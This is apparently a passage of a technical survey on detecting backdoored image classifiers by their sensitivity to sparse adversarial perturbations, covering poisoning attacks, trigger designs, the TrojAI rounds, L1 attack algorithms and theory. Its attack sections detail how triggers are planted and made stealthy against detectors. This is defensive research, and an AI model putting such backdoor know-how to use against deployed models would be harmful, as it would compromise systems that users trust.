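# Detecting trojaned image classifiers by their sensitivity to sparse adversarial perturbations

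## Trojaned classifiers and the task of detecting them

A trojaned (or backdoored) image classifier is a neural network that classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns an attacker's chosen class, the target class, to any image containing a particular hidden signal, the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored images to the training data, by editing the network's weights, or by training the network themselves and passing it on. The risk exists because many users download networks from public repositories or pay someone else to train them.

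Trojan detection is the task of telling a trojaned network from a clean one, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like. Some detectors test a network's sensitivity by making small changes to clean images, sometimes to only a few pixels, and measuring how easily its prediction changes. The reasoning is that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target class, so a search for small changes that alter the prediction should find the shortcut or something close to it.

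### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

The usual example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with a network that finds and classifies road signs, and a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on both the original and the doctored images, without changing its architecture.

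Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the labelled examples. The doctored images look like genuine stop signs except for the square, so the network can fit both only by basing its answer on the square. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the network's last convolutional layer, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

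A user who tests this network on held-out photographs will find little wrong with it, because the photographs contain no yellow squares to trigger the backdoor. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs partly offset this in the average. The drop is hard to notice because a user normally has no clean network to compare with. A version with a flower as its trigger scored 90.2%, slightly above the clean network.

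In symbols, let f be the classifier, x an image whose true class is y, and B the operation that adds the trigger. A trojaned classifier satisfies

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y),

where c gives the attacker's answer. Most often c is a constant, a single target class for every image. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images, from classes other than the target, that the network assigns to the target class.

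An attacker may need very few doctored images to get a high success rate. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 doctored images to a collection of about 600,000 face images. Each showed a face with a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on. The attack's success rate was above 90%, even though the attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data.

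### Trigger types

The simplest trigger is a pasted square, and many other kinds have since been developed. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) presented tools for making trojaned networks in bulk and noted that it was unclear whether success in detecting one trigger configuration would carry over to another. That depends on what the triggers do to an image.

A **patch** replaces the pixels in one region. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the operation as

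B(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m,

where p is the pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Polygon triggers are patches of a single colour.

A **blended** trigger, or watermark, lays a faint second picture k over the original image x: B(x) = αk + (1 − α)x, where α is the strength of the added picture. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. With 115 doctored images, they got success rates above 80%. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, where someone might notice the trigger, and raise it during the attack, because success increases with α.

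**Filter** triggers recolour the entire image like an Instagram filter, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Every pixel may change, so a defender has no compact region to find.

**Warp** triggers slightly shift an image's existing content and add nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, drew random displacements on a 4-by-4 grid, interpolated them smoothly across the image, and used the same distortion for every poisoned image. People trying to tell warped images from untouched ones misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. At first, networks trained this way learned pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp, and an existing detector caught them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other random warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond to the one chosen warp. The attack still succeeded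 more than 98% of the time on all four datasets.

**Sample-specific** triggers are different for every image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder network to hide a short text string in each picture as faint noise whose pattern depends on the picture. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack goes further by training the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different image. When they put mismatched triggers on images, the classifier still gave the correct class for 88% to 97% of them, depending on the dataset. Such triggers are a problem for any detector that looks for one change that works on many images. Li and colleagues argued that the main defences of the time all depended on a fixed trigger.

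**Clean-label** attacks can use any of the triggers above, but the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person inspecting the data sees no mislabelled images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that simply adding the trigger hardly works. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class, because the network could recognise the images by their ordinary features without relying on the trigger. They therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly to make those features harder to use than the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that inserts triggers through the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

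Attackers can also restrict which images a trigger affects. A universal trigger works on images of every class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) defines a source-specific trigger as one that makes the classifier assign images from a chosen source class to the target class but has no effect on other images.

### What the defender has

A defender can screen the training data, examine the finished network, or monitor the inputs it receives in use. Model-level detectors examine the finished network before deployment. The defender has the network and a few clean images of the kind it classifies, but no training data, no example of the trigger and no assurance that a trigger exists. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) justify these assumptions on the grounds that organisations acquire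 models from vendors and open repositories, with little or no knowledge of how the models were trained.

Defenders also differ in their access to the network. With white-box access, they can read its weights and compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. With black-box access, they can only submit images and see the outputs. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Neural Cleanse as a white-box detector. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that would make the network assign all clean images to that class, and it treats an abnormally small patch as the sign of a backdoor. The paper lists AEVA as a black-box detector. AEVA estimates gradients from repeated queries, so gradient-based methods are still possible without the weights, but they are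 slower.

### Adversarial perturbations

The small changes that sensitivity-based detectors apply are adversarial perturbations: changes to an input that somebody has computed in order to make a network misclassify it. The standard formulation looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the network's loss L, a measure of how wrong its answer is, within a fixed budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

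The norm ‖δ‖ determines which perturbations count as small. Common choices limit the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Sparse attacks instead use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and alter few pixels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve this problem. Starting at or near the original image, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step exceeds the budget, the algorithm moves the result to the nearest permitted point (the projection). It repeats this process a set number of times. To push an image towards a chosen class, the algorithm lowers the loss for that class instead.

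PGD normally produces a perturbation for one image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the network's predicted class on many images. Clean networks also have universal perturbations, which makes trojans difficult to detect because a patch trigger that works on every image behaves in much the same way. An attacker trains a trojan into the network, while an adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues concede that the two behave very similarly and that either could cause a strong misclassification when a patch is present.

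### How to score a detector

Most detectors compute a number for each network and flag the network if the number exceeds a threshold. The true detection rate is the share of trojaned networks flagged at that threshold, and the false detection rate is the share of clean networks flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so neither rate means much alone. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common trojaned networks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the networks in a test set are trojaned, nine in ten alarms are correct. If only one network in a hundred is trojaned, about one alarm in twelve is correct.

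AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned network above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Cross-entropy loss depends on the exact probabilities a detector outputs. If a detector outputs probability p that a network is trojaned, the loss for that network is −ln p if it is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. These losses are then averaged over all networks. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, which is the baseline to beat. Confident mistakes produce large losses. For example, an output of 0.99 for a clean network gives a loss of 4.6 for that network.

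AUC and cross-entropy can disagree. A detector that gives every trojaned network a 0.3 probability of being trojaned and every clean one 0.2 ranks them perfectly, for an AUC of 1. Yet on a balanced test set its cross-entropy is 0.71, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 0.5. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, and Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their time calibrating probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

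### The TrojAI image rounds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. In each round, it released a training set of networks labeled as clean or trojaned so developers could tune their detectors. It then ran the submitted detectors on networks it had withheld.

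| Round | Training networks | Test networks | Classes per network | Triggers | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | Polygons | No |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 | 144 | 5 to 25 | Polygons and five filters | No |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 | 288 | 5 to 25 | Polygons and five filters | Yes |

In all three rounds, the networks classified invented traffic signs that NIST had pasted onto photographs of roads, and their accuracy was above 99%. Half of the networks were trojaned. In round 1, described in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides and one random colour, placed on the sign and covering around 6% or around 20% of it. The round used three network architectures, and each network came with 100 clean example images from each of its five classes. Because of a software bug, four training networks and two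 test networks were labelled "poisoned" but had no trigger, so a flawless detector would have appeared to miss two trojans in the test set of 100 networks.

Round 2 was much more varied. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than twenty architectures, with triggers that affected one, two, or all source classes. Triggers could be polygons or any of five Instagram-style filters. The defender had 10 or 20 clean images per class. Reese and colleagues add that the test team often put triggers on images from unaffected classes and kept the correct labels, to stop a network from treating the polygon alone as a sign of the target class.

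Round 3 kept this design and added adversarial training, in which the network trains partly on adversarially perturbed images so that small perturbations affect it less. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the perturbations came from PGD or a faster method, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, in 10% or 30% of the training batches. The test team wanted to widen the gap between planted triggers and ordinary adversarial weaknesses. The change directly challenges any detector that measures sensitivity, because adversarial training alters that sensitivity.

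Round 4 opened on 17 December 2020 with subtler triggers. TrojAI (2020) announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* that one network could now contain several triggers, and that a trigger could be set to fire only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work only on a particular part of the sign. Later rounds extended the programme to object detection and language models.

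## How a sparse L1-bounded perturbation is found

Before searching for a small perturbation, a defender has to choose how to measure its size. Write the perturbation δ as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. (A colour image has three numbers per pixel.) Four measures are common:

- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.
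- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

Suppose an image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. One trigger is a 3-by-3 patch that changes nine pixels by 0.9 each. Another is a simple filter that brightens every pixel by 0.1.

| Trigger | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 9 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

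The patch and the filter have similar L2 norms, but the filter's L1 norm is almost ten times the patch's. When a perturbation changes k pixels by the same amount, its L1 norm is √k times its L2 norm. This factor is 3 for the patch and 28 for the filter. A search with an L1 budget of 10 can therefore reach the patch but not the filter, whereas an L2 budget of 3 allows both.

In *TOP*, which presents a trojan detector, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) suggest matching the norm to the trigger, with L0 or sparse L1 bounds for patches and L2 or L∞ bounds for watermarks. Instagram-style filters change an image greatly under any of these norms, so *TOP* handles them with a separate method.

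A perturbation found under an L1 bound is sparse because it maximises the loss within that bound. The bound alone does not force sparsity, since an L1 norm of 8.1 also allows a change of about 0.01 to all 784 pixels. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. A given change adds the same amount to the L1 norm at any pixel, so the loss rises most when all of the change is made where |gᵢ| is largest. The L2 norm squares each change, which penalises a large change to one pixel, so the best perturbation spreads over the image in proportion to the gradient. An L∞ bound limits each pixel separately, so the best perturbation changes every pixel as much as the bound allows.

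Finding the fewest pixels that must be changed to fool a network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always finds the best answer. According to *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019), the most common workaround is to minimise the L1 norm of the perturbation instead of the number of changed pixels, which gives a convex problem when the constraints are linear.

### Sparse L1 PGD

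PGD normally steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. With the L1 norm, that direction changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, so a nine-pixel patch takes at least nine steps. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, needed something faster because they wanted to generate L1 perturbations throughout adversarial training. Their attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), changes a chosen share of the pixels at every step:

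1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the current image. In trojan detection, the loss can measure disagreement with the network's own prediction for the unaltered image, so the search needs no labels.
2. Ignore pixels that are already black or white and that the gradient would push further.
3. Keep the gradient entries with the largest absolute values, replace each with its sign (+1 or −1), and set the rest to zero.
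4. Scale the result so that its L1 norm equals the step size, and add it to the perturbation. Every selected pixel changes by the same amount.
5. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it onto the L1 ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget.
6. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 1.

The projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets changes smaller than λ to zero, with λ set so that the new total equals the budget. For example, if the budget is 1 and three pixels have changed by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4, then λ is 0.15 and the changes become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Because it removes the smallest changes, the projection also helps keep the perturbation sparse.

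Huster and Ekwedike ran this attack with advertorch, a software library that Ding, Wang and Jin built for research on adversarial perturbations (*advertorch v0.1*, 2019). Its documentation defines the attack's sparsity setting as the "proportion of zeros in gradient updates". For an image of 784 pixels, a setting of 0.99 therefore keeps 1% of the gradient, or about eight pixels per step, and the default of 0.95 keeps about 39. Some papers instead give the proportion kept, which is 0.01 for a setting of 0.99.

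The setting limits how many pixels each step can change, so the finished perturbation can change more. Starting from the unaltered image, ten steps of eight pixels can change up to 80 pixels if every step selects new ones, although the projection may return some of them to their original values.

The library's other defaults are far too small to find a patch. They allow a total change of 0.3 in 40 steps of 0.01, which is less than a third of the change needed to turn one black pixel white. Huster and Ekwedike used a budget of 5 on 784-pixel images. Ten steps of 0.01 would cover only a fiftieth of that budget, so a larger budget also requires a larger step size.

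They also restarted the search from 50 random points, took ten steps from each, and kept the perturbation with the highest loss. Restarts help because the loss can have many peaks, and a search that follows the gradient climbs whichever one is nearby.

Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with one-pixel-per-step PGD on ordinary networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). With well-chosen sparsity, SLIDE reached a much higher loss over as many as 1,000 steps. The best sparsity depends on the network. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) tried five settings on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, each with a budget of 12. Changing 1% of the pixel values per step worked best on eight networks, 3% on three, and 0.1% on one. On one of the networks, SLIDE left 14.2% of images correctly classified when it changed 1% of values per step, but 59.4% when it changed 10%. A defender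 who used only the 10% setting would think that network much less sensitive than it is.

### Pixel limits and L1-APGD

SLIDE projects the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clips the pixels, which can leave part of the budget unused. In the example above, if the first pixel started at 0.6, it could rise by only 0.4. The projection gives changes of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.4, and the total falls to 0.75. A quarter of the budget is unused, even though the other two pixels could have changed more.

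The solution is to project onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits. If uᵢ is the proposed change to a pixel and rᵢ is the room it has in that direction, the size of the new change is

max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)).

Here λ is zero if the result already fits the budget, and otherwise it is just large enough to make the result fit. In the example, λ is zero and the changes become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which use the whole budget of 1. Croce and Hein showed that this exact projection takes about the same time as the ordinary one. They also proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger L1 norm than the exact projection, and gives a smaller one under fairly weak conditions.

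In Croce and Hein's simulations, projecting and then clipping left the most budget unused when a step changed few pixels. With fewer than 50 values changed per step, the perturbation ended up well inside the budget, while the exact projection used all of it. SLIDE has this problem because it changes only about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image per step. The pixel limits matter most for L1 attacks because L1 budgets are large compared with how much one pixel can change. Croce and Hein used an L1 budget of 12, whereas the usual budgets are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

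The pixel limits also change the best step. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, the attack should start with the pixels that have the largest gradients, pushing each to black or white until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by half the range on average, so a budget of ε is enough to change roughly 2ε pixels. For a budget of 12, Croce and Hein calculated an average of 24.7 pixels. By the same rule, a budget of 5 is enough for between ten and eleven pixels, not far from the eight that a sparsity of 0.99 selects in a 784-pixel image.

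L1-APGD uses the exact projection and adjusts the sparsity as it runs. The first steps change a fifth of all pixel values, to explore quickly. After every 4% of the iterations, the algorithm counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed, and sets the next steps to change two-thirds as many. If this number has almost stopped falling, the algorithm divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it goes back to the largest step size and continues from the best perturbation.

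The full version also runs the first 30% of its iterations at three times the real budget, the next 30% at twice the budget and the last 40% at the budget itself. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the perturbation onto the smaller set. Starting with a larger budget gives the search a better starting point, because the strongest perturbations usually lie on the edge of the permitted set and are hard to reach from inside it.

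Croce and Hein compared the attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With 100 iterations each, L1-APGD beat SLIDE on eleven of the twelve networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. On the two networks for which they plotted progress, L1-APGD did better in 25 iterations than the older PGD attacks did in 100.

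### Frank-Wolfe attacks and newer methods

Frank-Wolfe attacks avoid projection. At each step, they use the gradient to estimate which permitted perturbation would most improve the attack objective, then move the current perturbation part of the way towards it. Any weighted average of two perturbations within the L1 budget is also within it, so the search never leaves the permitted set. With a plain L1 budget, the perturbation chosen at each step puts the whole budget on one pixel. Other permitted sets can produce other structures, such as changes confined to blocks of neighbouring pixels.

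In Tramèr and Boneh's comparison, a Frank-Wolfe attack did much worse than a well-tuned SLIDE. They attributed this to its step size, which shrinks with every iteration, so the first few steps influence the result too much and the search can get stuck near a poor solution.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the sparsity of perturbations from L1-APGD and from a Frank-Wolfe attack that uses a norm very close to L1. On most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels, although its perturbations looked sparser by a less strict measure. The number of pixels changed therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. Both attacks generally produced less sparse perturbations on adversarially trained networks.

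*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits both the total change to an image and the change to any one pixel. With an L1 budget of 8.1 and a limit of 0.1 per pixel, for example, an attack has to change at least 81 pixels to use the whole budget. Varying the per-pixel limit revealed differences in the attacks' effectiveness that would not appear in a test without that limit. The paper also describes SAIF, a Frank-Wolfe attack that jointly optimises a mask with an L1 budget, which controls where the image changes, and a perturbation with an L∞ budget, which controls how much it changes.

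### A fixed budget or a penalty

The attacks above fix a budget and look for the highest loss within it. The alternative is to look for a perturbation that changes the prediction and to charge for its size. The elastic-net attack does this by minimising

c · M(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁,

where M is the margin by which the original class still leads. M is zero once another class is ahead, and from then on the search only tries to make the perturbation smaller. The weight c sets how much changing the prediction matters compared with keeping the perturbation small.

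Araujo (2019) wrote a version for advertorch in *ead.py*. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the first two terms, then subtracts β from the size of every change and sets those smaller than β to zero. The L1 projection does the same with λ, but λ is chosen to keep the total within a budget, whereas β is fixed and the total is not limited. To find a suitable c, the code starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten until a value works. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. By default it does this nine times and keeps the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction.

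Penalizing the perturbation's L1 norm gives a distance for each image, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found. Fixing an L1 budget instead measures how often the prediction changes within that budget. Using the same budget for every network makes them easy to compare, unless it is so small that no network is fooled or so large that all are. Neural Cleanse uses a penalty to search for the smallest patch.

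Using the penalty takes more computing time because the search has to run again for each value of c. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein measured about 105 seconds for the elastic-net attack, 25 for SLIDE and 27 for L1-APGD. The extra time does not necessarily make the attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 perturbations, Tramèr and Boneh measured a robust accuracy of 66.6% under both SLIDE and the elastic-net attack.

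### Why a weak attack understates sensitivity

The measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because an attack that finds no perturbation within the budget that changes the network's prediction may have missed one that a better search would find. This bound can be far too low. Croce and Hein retested a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 59.6% and measured 7.6% using a set of stronger attacks. They also trained a network on perturbations from ten-step SLIDE. It still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to zero.

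Sometimes the gradient is misleading. Tramèr and Boneh studied an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. It classified 66.9% of images correctly under SLIDE, but only 15.0% under an attack that does not use gradients. The network's first layer had learned to respond very little to pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, so their gradients were almost all zero and gave SLIDE no basis for choosing which pixels to brighten. The problem did not appear on CIFAR-10, where a network trained in the same way had 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 52.7% under the gradient-free attack.

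A trojan detector only has to rank networks, but an attack can distort the ranking by underestimating some networks' sensitivity more than others'. A trojaned network can pass for a clean one if the search misses its shortcut. Croce and Hein's results include a reversal of this kind between two networks with no planted trojans, one of which had a design that makes gradients unreliable. After a single run of SLIDE, that network had a robust accuracy of 33.3% and the other 32.3%, so it looked slightly less sensitive. Ten random restarts reversed the order, lowering the figures to 22.5% and 28.1%. The set of stronger attacks gave 16.9% and 24.0%.

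## Why a backdoor should make a network more sensitive

Measuring a network's sensitivity accurately helps detect trojans only if backdoors raise that sensitivity. No one has proved that they do in the deep networks used in practice, so support for the claim comes from geometric arguments, theorems about much simpler networks, and experiments on trojaned networks.

### A trigger as a built-in universal perturbation

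A fixed trigger changes every image in much the same way and moves almost all of them to the target class. Huster and Ekwedike therefore argue that a trojaned network has a universal perturbation built into it. If an attack on a single image finds this perturbation, or something close to it, what it finds should work on other images too.

They extend the argument to any trigger that a hyperplane separates from clean images. Let W be a list of weights, one per pixel, b a constant, and T(x) the image x with the trigger added. The hyperplane separates the two kinds of image if, in nearly every case,

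W·x + b < 0 and W·T(x) + b > 0.

A network can easily learn such a rule in training. Changing an image in the direction of W, as far as the budget allows, then raises the score on the left and should push almost any image into the target class.

The 3-by-3 patch from the previous section changes nine black pixels by 0.9 each. Suppose the network detects it by adding up the nine pixel values and subtracting 4. A clean image that is black in that corner scores −4, and the patch raises the score to 4.1. An attack only has to raise the score above zero, which it can do by brightening five of the nine pixels by 0.9 each. The total change is 4.5, which fits within Huster and Ekwedike's L1 budget of 5 even though the full patch does not. The same five pixels work on every image with a black corner. An attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can raise the score by only 0.28.

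Huster and Ekwedike tested which triggers a hyperplane can separate by poisoning the training data of logistic regression models, which can only learn flat boundaries. They used Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With a checkerboard patch or a watermark as the trigger, the models assigned the attacker's chosen label to all triggered images. Their accuracy on clean images was 84%, the same as without poisoning.

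A deep network could use the same rule, but it doesn't have to. The argument also fails for triggers whose effect depends on the image. For example, a trigger might reflect a pixel's value around its average, making bright pixels dark and dark pixels bright. No single perturbation does both, and the average value of W·x stays the same. Warps and sample-specific triggers also change each image differently. Yet Huster and Ekwedike found that perturbations transferred unusually well between images even in networks with triggers they had designed to be non-linear. They called this surprising, and the hyperplane argument does not explain it.

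### The distance to the target class

*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) bases its argument on the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a network's answer changes. A poisoned training image is an ordinary image of one class with a trigger added, and the network has to assign it to another class, the target class. The boundary must therefore bend so that part of the target class's region lies close to images of other classes.

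They define the energy of a perturbation as its L1 norm and compare the energy needed to move images of class A into class B, at a given success rate, in clean and trojaned networks. They hypothesize that moving images from A to B takes less energy in the trojaned network, and that moving them from B to A does too. They illustrate this hypothesis with a sketch of a two-dimensional boundary but do not prove it.

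Part of the argument can be made exact. If the trigger works on an image x, then T(x) lies in the target region, so the distance from x to that region is at most ‖T(x) − x‖ in any norm. For the nine-pixel patch, this gives an L1 distance of at most 8.1 and an L2 distance of at most 2.7. The bound does not depend on a hyperplane, so it also covers warps and sample-specific triggers, but these can change many pixels, which may make their L1 bound too large to be useful.

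For a single image, the bound is often not very useful. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 usually fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the patch's bound is more than five times as large. The bound is more useful for a perturbation that has to move many images to the same class. A network with this patch trigger is certain to have such a perturbation with an L1 norm of about 8, while a clean network may need a much larger one.

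The argument also supports only one of the two inequalities. When every poisoned image is labelled as class B, training moves part of B's region towards the images of class A, but there is no obvious reason why this should make images of B easier to move into A.

### Theorems about simple networks

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, present two theorems in support of their detector, TRODO. Both concern adversarial risk. For a function h, such as a network's loss or output, this is the average increase that the worst perturbation of length α can cause:

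risk = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of h(x + δ) − h(x)] ≈ α · E‖∇h(x)‖.

E is the average over images, ∇h is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the norm is L2. The approximation becomes exact as α shrinks to zero.

Theorem 1 concerns images slightly outside the training distribution. It describes them through moments, which are averages of products of pixel values: the first-order moments are the pixel means, and the second-order moments are the averages of squares and pairwise products. Mirzaei and colleagues add s to every moment of order k and leave all the others unchanged. The risk on the shifted distribution is then at least

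α|s|C − α‖E∇h(x)‖,

where the average in the second term is over the original distribution and C depends on the network's higher derivatives. If C is not zero, this lower bound grows in proportion to |s|.

The theorem applies to any fixed network, whether or not it has a backdoor. It gives a reason to test networks on unfamiliar images, as TRODO does, but no reason to expect a trojaned network to react more strongly than a clean one. It is also an idealisation, because pixel values are bounded and, by Müntz's theorem on polynomial approximation, two distributions on a bounded range cannot differ in their moments of only one order.

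Theorem 2 does include a backdoor. The training set has n clean images, whose labels are a fixed linear function of the pixels, w*·x, and m poisoned images, each an image plus the same trigger t, all with the label y_c. The model, which is either linear or a two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), minimises the squared error over both sets. The proof for the two-layer network uses a first-order approximation around the initial weights, known as the neural tangent kernel. The theorem states that, as n grows without limit, the risk on clean images is Ω((m/n)‖t‖), meaning it is at least a constant times the poisoning ratio times the trigger's length, once that product is large enough.

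The linear case is simple enough to solve directly, and the solution supports a weaker claim. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, its weight vector, so the risk is α times that vector's length. Suppose the clean pixel values are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and w* has no component in the trigger's direction. Write r for m/n and τ for ‖t‖. The trained model's weight in the trigger's direction is

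r · y_c · τ / (1 + r + rτ²).

For a short trigger, the weight grows in proportion to rτ, as in the theorem. It falls once τ exceeds √((1 + r)/r). With r = 0.1 and y_c = 1, the weight is 0.08 at τ = 1, peaks at 0.15 near τ = 3.3, and falls to 0.05 at τ = 20. A long trigger adds a lot to the model's output, so a small weight is enough to produce the attacker's label.

The growth in Theorem 2 therefore cannot continue for large triggers, even in the theorem's simplest case. The published proof multiplies a lower bound on the size of a matrix by a lower bound on the size of a vector, which does not give a lower bound on the size of their product. The direct solution also fits the boundary argument, in which a smaller trigger forces the target region closer to clean images.

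In the same example, poisoning also shrinks the weights in all other directions by a factor of 1 + r, because the poisoned images have the same label whatever else they show. If the trigger's weight is small, the model's total sensitivity can fall. A backdoor is then easier to detect with an attack that finds the trigger's direction than by averaging sensitivity over all directions.

The theorem assumes conditions very different from those in a trojaned deep network. In the approximation used for the two-layer case, the network's internal features hardly change during training, whereas Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that responded specifically to the trigger. The theorem also requires a trigger that adds the same t to every image, so it doesn't cover warps or sample-specific triggers.

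The theorem guarantees even less for L1 budgets, where the largest first-order increase is the budget times the gradient's largest entry, not its Euclidean length. In an image of d pixels, that entry can be smaller than the length by a factor of √d, which is 28 for 784 pixels. The factor is only 3 if the gradient is spread evenly over a nine-pixel patch, so an L1 attack benefits most when the trigger is compact. The first-order approximation is also doubtful at budgets of 5 or 12, which are large enough to turn several pixels completely black or white.

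### Whether attacks use the backdoor

If a backdoor makes a network easy to attack, an attack on a clean image should affect the same neurons as the trigger. Fares and Nandakumar tested this in *Attack To Defend* on networks with a visible patch trigger, trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. They gave each network a clean image and the same image with the trigger, and selected the 10,000 neurons whose activations differed most. Then they ran an adversarial attack on the clean image and selected the 10,000 neurons that the attack changed most.

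The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If 5,000 neurons are in both sets and 15,000 are in at least one, the overlap is about 0.33. It tended to be higher in trojaned networks than in clean ones on both datasets, although the size of the gap varied with the architecture and the type of backdoor.

The result fits the hypothesis but has another possible explanation. The trigger changes a trojaned network's prediction but not a clean network's, while the attack changes both. Neurons near the output that respond to any change in prediction would therefore raise the overlap in trojaned networks, even if the attack never used the backdoor.

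Comparing attacks that end in the target class with attacks that end elsewhere helps to separate the two explanations. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and processes them together with an extra class token, which collects the information for the final answer. At each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted the network's activations for clean images from those for the same images with the trigger, then averaged the differences to get a single backdoor direction.

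To check that the direction controls the backdoor, they chose one layer's direction r, scaled to length 1, and removed it from the network's weight matrices:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

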